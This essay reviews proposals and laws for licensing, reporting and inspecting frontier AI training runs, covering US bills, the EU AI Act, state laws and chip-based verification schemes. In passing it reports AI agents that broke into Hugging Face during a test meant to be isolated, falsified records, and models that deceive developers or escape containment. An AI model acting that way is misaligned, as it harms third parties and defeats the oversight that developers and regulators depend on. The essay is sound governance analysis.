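Many opponents thought licensing would mainly help the companies asking for it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning group fast.ai, responded to the white paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that licences would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the strongest models and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), added that licensing would not keep dangerous models from others for long, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

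Anderljung and colleagues expected frontier models to cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, so the rules would affect only a few rich companies. This is a good answer for students and small start-ups, but it is less convincing for a well-funded newcomer, which would have to satisfy a regulator that the established companies already knew well. Anderljung and colleagues treated capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, as an unsolved problem. They suggested making people wait before moving between a company and the regulator. They pointed out that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called readers' suspicion of this "healthy".

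Howard's objection applies most strongly to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can't promise to control misuse of a model that strangers run on their own computers, so a strict release licence could amount to a ban on publishing frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues called publishing less advanced models "an important public good" and wanted more caution only at the frontier. But as the frontier advances, a fixed threshold will eventually catch models that are no longer unusual, including many open ones. If the threshold rises too, a model that was once too dangerous to publish may need no licence a few years later, although it is no less dangerous than before. A fair system would have to judge what a model adds to what people can already do.

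### Can a regulator know enough?

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for doubt about regulation. The first, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The second, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons, Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure rules, but by June Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding regulation.

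A more practical problem is that the tests are immature. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depended on methods "that do not yet exist". A licensing authority with poor tests might hold up a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

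However, companies already use these same immature tests to decide whether to release their models, and waiting for better methods leaves that decision to the companies. A public body can also learn by doing the work, as CAISI has done through dozens of evaluations. This is a reason to start with a modest licence and add requirements as the tests improve, provided the law allows the regulator to add them.

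### Is compute a good trigger?

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a company could then train an equally dangerous one without applying for a licence.

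Compute is still useful for deciding who has to apply, but it is a much worse way to decide whether a model is safe, and a good law would use the tests for that. The law should also let the regulator lower the compute threshold as methods improve. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower it.

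### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants

Other dangerous industries often need permission at more than one stage, so there is precedent for licensing AI training separately from release. In the United States, an aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype and a type certificate for the finished design. A drug company has to file an application before testing a new drug on people and get approval before selling it. Companies have traditionally needed a permit to build a nuclear plant and a separate licence to run it.

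Licensing a training run most resembles drug approval when the authority approves the run in stages. Researchers test a new drug on a few people before giving it to thousands, and evaluators could similarly test a model before the company uses more computation to train it. But Amodei says drugs usually take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. If an AI authority took even one year, companies would already have surpassed the models it was judging.

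Aircraft regulators have a century of experience with how aircraft fail, and AI regulators have nothing comparable. Aircraft regulators can tell a manufacturer how strong a wing has to be, and engineers can load the wing until it breaks. No test can yet show as conclusively whether a model will try to escape its developer's control. Aircraft certification also shows the risk of relying on the industry's own employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

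A nuclear plant is hard to hide and cannot be copied, so an inspector who shuts down a reactor has dealt with most of the danger. Closing a data centre does nothing about a stolen copy of the model, so security during training matters even more for AI than the nuclear comparison suggests. Amodei prefers the aircraft comparison for now, but thinks the most powerful AI could soon be more like nuclear material that can be made into weapons, and might then need stricter rules.

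### Anthropic's proposals of June and October

In the June essay, Amodei proposed requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment or otherwise deter it. Amodei also wanted rules on security and incident reporting, and protection against political favouritism.

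The proposal would require tests and let the government stop a release, but it would not require a licence to start training. Amodei's list includes security standards for a model's parameters, which would help prevent theft before release. But the power to block deployment would not cover internal use.

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the bill would still require outside evaluators to assess companies, but would let the evaluators certify themselves as qualified. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what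 counted as a safe model.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from letting the model go ahead. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought this might make a dangerous release even harder to stop.

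Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. The Trump administration had recently targeted the company, and an official who can ban a model can also use that power to punish a critic. In June, Amodei had asked for protection against such retaliation. But a court can protect a company by reviewing an order quickly after the government issues it. If officials had to win in court first, a dangerous model could do harm for weeks. Hashim did find some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, including better rules on security and ways to deal with models that escape containment.

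Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. In 2023, critics worried that big companies would ask for rules too strict for their rivals to meet. Anthropic's draft shows that regulatory capture can also occur when a company helps write rules too weak to restrain it.

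### The FRONTIER Act licenses the evaluators

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes a bill that would place more duties on larger companies. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish safety information when they deploy a model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed the framework.

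The very largest companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), which could see the company's unredacted records at any time. Only the IVO needs a licence. To get one, it has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the tests and methods it plans to use. The regulator can revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete, or if models the IVO approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had warned the company and recommended an adequate fix.

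The IVO would judge whether the expected benefits of a company's model outweighed the remaining risk of catastrophe. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes a drug usually gets both. Customers and shareholders would get much of the benefit of a frontier model, while a catastrophe could kill people who had never used it.

A company counts as very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. A company that had spent $20 billion building a model but had not yet sold anything would fall outside both upper tiers. That is a strange gap in a bill about catastrophic risk, because a model can be dangerous before it earns any money.

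The company would not need approval before training or release, but the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This sequence is better than the one in Anthropic's draft because the government can act first and the company still gets a prompt chance to object.

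The July bill set a high bar for an emergency. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* on the forum LessWrong observed that the government would learn about many smaller incidents but could "still only act on large events". For example, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, but one break-in at a software company would not by itself have met the bill's definition. Officials would have had to show that the same agents could foreseeably do something much worse.

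The July version would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. An earlier draft had proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte's side wanted one national standard, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding a patchwork of state rules among the bill's aims. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to overriding state laws and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In November Trahan published a revised version that would let states go further than the federal rules, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision also added the risk from AI that builds more powerful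 AI. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

### MONITOR and SAFE AI go further

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His bill goes further than monitoring. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. A review like the one of GPT-6 Astra, for example, would become compulsory.

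The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline in November and a discussion draft by early December. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended things their models did to third parties, so OpenAI could have owed Hugging Face compensation. Violations would carry civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

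The SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI regulate development by making companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they used to build frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These limits could matter more than a single approval decision before a run, because they would still apply during training.

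This table compares the proposals. None is law.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Approval before training or release | What lets the government block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | A government agency or authorised private testers | Tests required, but no licence | A finding of unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Not in Amodei's list |
| Anthropic, October draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Neither | A federal court order | Overrides frontier AI laws; wording to be revised |
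| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Neither | In the July text, a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden in July; stronger laws stay in the revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Release | Refusal of approval | Stronger laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | No training licence; tests before internal use and release | A finding of unacceptable danger, or an emergency order | Stronger laws stay |

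Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills and do not report that any would require a company to get permission to begin training. The proposals have become stricter in other ways since 2023, but they still do not include the licence for development that Altman suggested. MONITOR's approval before release would not have covered the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to covering it, but the attack happened during a test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and evaluators might well have allowed such a test.

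The SAFE AI draft also comes closest to what safety groups asked for in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a continued right for states to pass stronger laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would protect state laws, but Hashim and colleagues note that it has no binding federal safety standards.

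Each bill would need a capable regulator, and the July version of FRONTIER did little to provide one. It gave a new Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the definitions created this office. Under the SAFE AI draft, the government would do the testing itself, so it would need even more expert staff and would have to compete for them with companies that can pay far more.

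The politics became more favourable in the November elections, when Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. So far, Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three current bills.

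The SAFE AI draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it and Trump signed it in January 2027, government evaluators might not begin their required testing until July 2028.

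## What the law now requires of a training run

None of the bills before Congress has become law, so the rules developers must follow in December 2026 come mainly from the European Union and California. Rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States previously had a national rule on large training runs, but it lasted less than 15 months.

### Executive Order 14110

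President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *EO 14110* (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with dangerous uses. Until the department chose its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

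A company had to report any training it was doing or planning, how it protected that training from attack, and who held the model's parameters. It also had to report the results of its safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, had to report its location and total computing power. Neither rule would have covered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because its training used less than half the operations that triggered the first rule and a sixth of the chips that triggered the second.

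The order was meant to give the government notice of a training run before it began. Its reporting section gave officials no power to inspect a data centre or to delay or stop a run, so they had to rely on what the company reported. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced the reporting duty.

### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before using the model for anything except training and testing, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each year whether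 the developer was complying.

SB 1047 did not require a licence, but its duties began early enough to deal with theft and internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

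Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* recalls that critics had attacked the "heavy-handed mandates" in SB 1047. Governor Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models, but that is a reason to add rules for small models, not to drop the rules for large ones. He vetoed the bill, then signed SB 53 a year later to the day. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of that law. SB 53 keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its audit and the duties it imposed before training.

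### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It puts the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and would cover a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission explains that the rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

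A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The two weeks can start before the training run does, because a company can usually tell in advance that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The introduction to the Act makes the same point.

*Article 55* then requires the company to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from development. The company must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

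These duties are broad, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that spells out one way of meeting them. TechBriefly reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework, tests the model at chosen points during development, and sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. The company also reports serious security breaches, including theft of a model's parameters, within five days.

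The Code asks for independent evaluators as well as the company's own tests. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches properly and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable in principle, but there are so few qualified evaluators that companies might need it often, including for the most novel models, which are the hardest to test.

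### What the Commission can inspect

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

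Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states before evaluating a model. It may do so only to check a company's compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists.

Once the European Commission has grounds, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it access a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and allows for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic offered METR similar access a month later, but did so voluntarily and could withdraw it, whereas a company that refuses the Commission can be fined.

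The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could count against many of the most experienced people, since METR and others learned the job by working with the companies.

The Commission can also order a company to switch off logs that would record what its inspectors do. This stops the company from learning which tests they run and preparing the model for them. It also makes theft of the model harder to notice, because logs are one of the main ways to detect it. In its April comments on a draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for better protection of models' security and stronger rights of defence. The final text requires the outside experts to have their own security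 measures, though their access still adds a second place from which the model could be stolen.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market if the company appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

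All these requirements depend on a model reaching the European market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on sale. The Act would therefore be hard to apply to a research prototype that a company never intends to release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

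### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois now have laws with much of the same wording. The three laws cover "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the dangers of internal use. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. No earlier American law required these summaries, which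 give officials some information about models the public has never seen.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
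| Statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

The laws also make a company follow its own framework. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer can be fined for breaking its published rules or making a materially false statement about them. This gives the threshold policies some legal force for the first time. If a company promised in its framework to halt training at a certain danger level and then carried on, California's attorney general could sue. But the company can still rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes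 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its unconditional promise to pause without breaking such a law.

A company must report the theft of a model's parameters, or the loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. It must also report catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. So if criminals copied a frontier model but had not yet hurt anyone, the company would not have to tell any of the three states. A report made after the harm would be much less useful as a warning.

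OpenAI's agents did not injure anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so that part of the definition would not have applied either. The only other rule that might apply requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents did falsify some records, during a test meant to measure something else. It is a poor result that a lawyer could argue either way about whether the rule covers what was probably the most alarming AI incident of the year.

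New York's version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds an office in the state's financial regulator. The large developers pay for the office, which can write rules that require more reporting. The governor signed this final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature had originally passed an audit requirement too, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiation with heavy industry influence.

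New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners and contacts. Unlike a licence application, it cannot be rejected under either law because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require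 the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes.

Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture's joint project with Anthropic would be an early test of what the term means.

The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any important departures, and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This is an improvement, but the auditor mostly checks the company against its own framework. The law sets no minimum for how safe that framework has to be, so a company could pass by following an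 undemanding one.

### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government has asked little of AI developers and has tried to restrain state regulation. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its own AI law seven months later.

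On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process for deciding which models the order covers. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and that the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirements".

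A company can therefore decline to take part, or take part and ignore the government's concerns. The order also deals with access before release, and by then the training run may have been over for months. Some opponents fear that the order will lead to compulsory reviews later, or that companies that stay out will suffer for it. The second fear has some basis, since the government is a large customer. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, because nobody can tell in advance what it requires.

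### One run, step by step

A hypothetical large American company has signed the EU's Code and already sells frontier models in Europe and all three states. On 4 January 2027 it decides on a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP for its next model, which it also plans to sell in Europe. Training starts in Texas on 1 February, on 100,000 chips as fast as those Meta used for Llama 3.1. The run passes the European threshold on the third day and the American threshold after about 29 days, and ends on 31 March. The company's staff start using the model in April, and customers get it on 1 July.

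| When | What the company does | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | Files its disclosure statements | New York and Illinois |
| By 18 January | Gives notice that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| During the run | Follows its published framework; tests the model at the points it has chosen | Nobody, unless something goes wrong |
| Every three months, or as agreed | Summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California, New York and Illinois, in confidence |
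| After a critical safety incident | Reports it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California | The three states |
| After a serious incident under EU rules | Reports it without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| From about 1 June, if it wishes | Opens the model to government testers | US government |
| By 1 July | Publishes a report on the model, and sends a fuller one to Europe | The public; the EU's AI Office |
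| During 2028 | Has its first compulsory audit, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report | Illinois and the public |

Only the European Commission receives notice of this particular run before it starts. A company might argue that it doesn't have to give notice that early, since the Act excludes models still in development, but the duty to notify once it knows that a model "will" meet the threshold suggests otherwise. If the company had no plans to sell the model in Europe, it could probably finish the run without telling any government that the run had begun.

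### Who could enter, inspect or stop it

None of the three state laws lets an official enter the data centre in Texas, test the model or order the company to stop training. A state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. If the company had revenue of $20 billion a year, it would take in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, in about 26 minutes. If it failed to file in New York for all 58 days of the run, the daily penalties would total $58,000. Embarrassment, and perhaps fear of a lawsuit from someone else, would probably affect the company's decisions more than either penalty.

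The European Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million. It could also demand access to the model and the infrastructure that hosts it. But neither Article 92 nor the July regulation describes a right to force entry to a building, so the Commission would respond to a refusal with a fine. It can keep a model off the European market, but neither text mentions an order to stop training. The threat of losing European customers might persuade a company to pause training, but only if it cared more about those customers than about what the model could do for its own research.

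### Is disclosure enough?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the main argument for SB 53, which is that starting with structured transparency builds up evidence for later regulation without stalling a valuable technology. Legislators had good reasons to find this attractive in 2025, since they did not know which tests worked or how often things went wrong inside the companies, and a detailed rule based on a bad guess could have lasted for years. Disclosure requirements also add fairly little burden for companies that already publish frameworks, and they force less careful companies to publish them too. Employees who see a company break its published rules can report it, and all three states give them at least some protection.

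Disclosure laws can also expand. New York's office can add reporting requirements without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Within a year, Illinois had taken California's text and added an audit requirement.

The case against relying on disclosure is that a company can only report what it knows and will mostly report what makes it look good. Anthropic could not have reported the false murder tip during the 72 days it did not know about it. A ban on false statements would not have covered its public account of how much AI was speeding up its research, because that account was accurate, though calmer in tone than the private one METR read. In both cases, someone found the useful information by searching internal records. The NYU Stern Center welcomed the Illinois audit for a similar reason, since it makes companies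 show that they have followed their own standards.

The other weakness is that the most detailed documents appear only at release, so a regulator can learn a lot from them for the next training run but can do nothing about the one they describe.

Starting with disclosure was defensible in 2025, when there was little evidence about how companies behaved. There is much more evidence now, and it supports inspection. California's law provides for no inspector, and Illinois will not have an auditor until 2028. For now, only the Commission can insist on examining a model itself, and it must first have a reason to do so.

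## How outsiders could detect and verify a large training run

The rules on training runs mostly rely on companies to report their own. If a company didn't report a run, or one government wanted to check on another's companies, outsiders would have to find the run and work out its size. Most proposals for doing this start with the chips.

A training run needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms without leaving much trace, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, recommends computing power as a point of control because frontier training requires it and because it is easier to monitor than the other inputs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit MIRI, notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that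 most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

A simple calculation shows the scale. At the speed Meta got from its H100 chips, about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations a second × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $25,000 each, the price assumed by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the chips alone would cost more than $700 million. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 20 megawatts. Rahman thinks nobody can hide a frontier data centre, because satellite images and records from the power grid give it away. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, and whether the owner has more of them somewhere else.

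### Reports, identity checks and a chip register

Some measures proposed in 2023 needed no new technology. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) advised the US government to make developers report training runs above a certain size. It suggested starting with a voluntary scheme in which companies shared information before and during training. Reporting became compulsory later that year, but only until January 2025.

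A company can also rent chips from a cloud provider, so Schuett and colleagues wanted providers to identify customers who bought very large amounts of computing power, much as banks have to identify theirs. Providers could begin with signs they can see without looking at a customer's model, such as unusually large transfers of data to China. A customer could evade these checks by spreading the work over several providers under different names, so a regulator would need to compare the providers' records.

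They also proposed a register of advanced chips, with random checks on how the owners were using them. The original purpose was to catch people smuggling chips to China in breach of American export controls, but a regulator could also use the register to see who owned enough chips for a frontier run. The register alone would not show whether those chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

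### Shavit's scheme

The best-known plan for finding that out is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The plan is meant to let inspectors check the size and content of a training run without making the developer publish its model or data. It works like this:

1. Every so often, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the model's parameters, also called weights, in the chip's memory. The chip stores a fingerprint of them, a short code that somebody can recalculate from the same weights but can't use to recover them.

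2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the code, the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and copies of the weights saved along the way.

3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of who owns them, and read their logs.

4. The developer has to explain every fingerprint by pointing to the place in its records where those weights appear. Inspectors recalculate the fingerprint from the saved copy. They also repeat short stretches of the training to check that the recorded steps really lead from one saved copy to the next.

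5. Once the record holds up, the inspectors can use it to add up the computation and check whether the run followed the rules. A fingerprint that matches no record is evidence of a run the developer did not declare.

Inspectors repeat only short stretches because repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original. Also, because training starts from random numbers, two honest runs of the same procedure can end with different, equally valid weights, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out. But if the developer has committed to a starting point and a sequence of data, repeating a few steps from there should give almost exactly the same result each time.

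The sampling is surprisingly cheap. Suppose that 5% of the chips in the directory took part in an undeclared run. A chip picked at random has a 95% chance of having had no part in it, so the chance that a sample of 59 chips includes at least one from the run is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95.

If the run's share of the directory stays at 5%, the sample can stay the same size however large the directory is. But a run of a given size makes up a smaller share of a larger directory. The 29,000 chips in the example above are 5% of 580,000 but only 0.29% of 10 million, where inspectors would have to sample about 1,030 chips to have the same chance of finding one of the 29,000.

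This arithmetic assumes that the directory is complete and that the owner can't predict or swap the chips inspectors choose. It also assumes that every chip in the run logged at least one snapshot that the owner can't erase or alter. If only half of the chips in the run had a usable snapshot, inspectors would need to check 119 chips instead of 59. If an owner could claim that an incriminating chip had broken and been thrown away, the calculation would be of little use, so inspectors would have to treat missing chips as suspicious.

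The scheme needs chips with trustworthy logging. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. Shavit also recognised that the scheme works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance.

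### Listening to the power supply

Researchers have made more progress on sensors that work with existing chips. During training, a large group of chips calculates at high power, then exchanges results at lower power, and repeats this about once a second. Power use is much less regular when a model is answering users. An inspector's own sensor on the power cable can detect the difference, and its readings are harder for the operator to fake than those from the operator's software.

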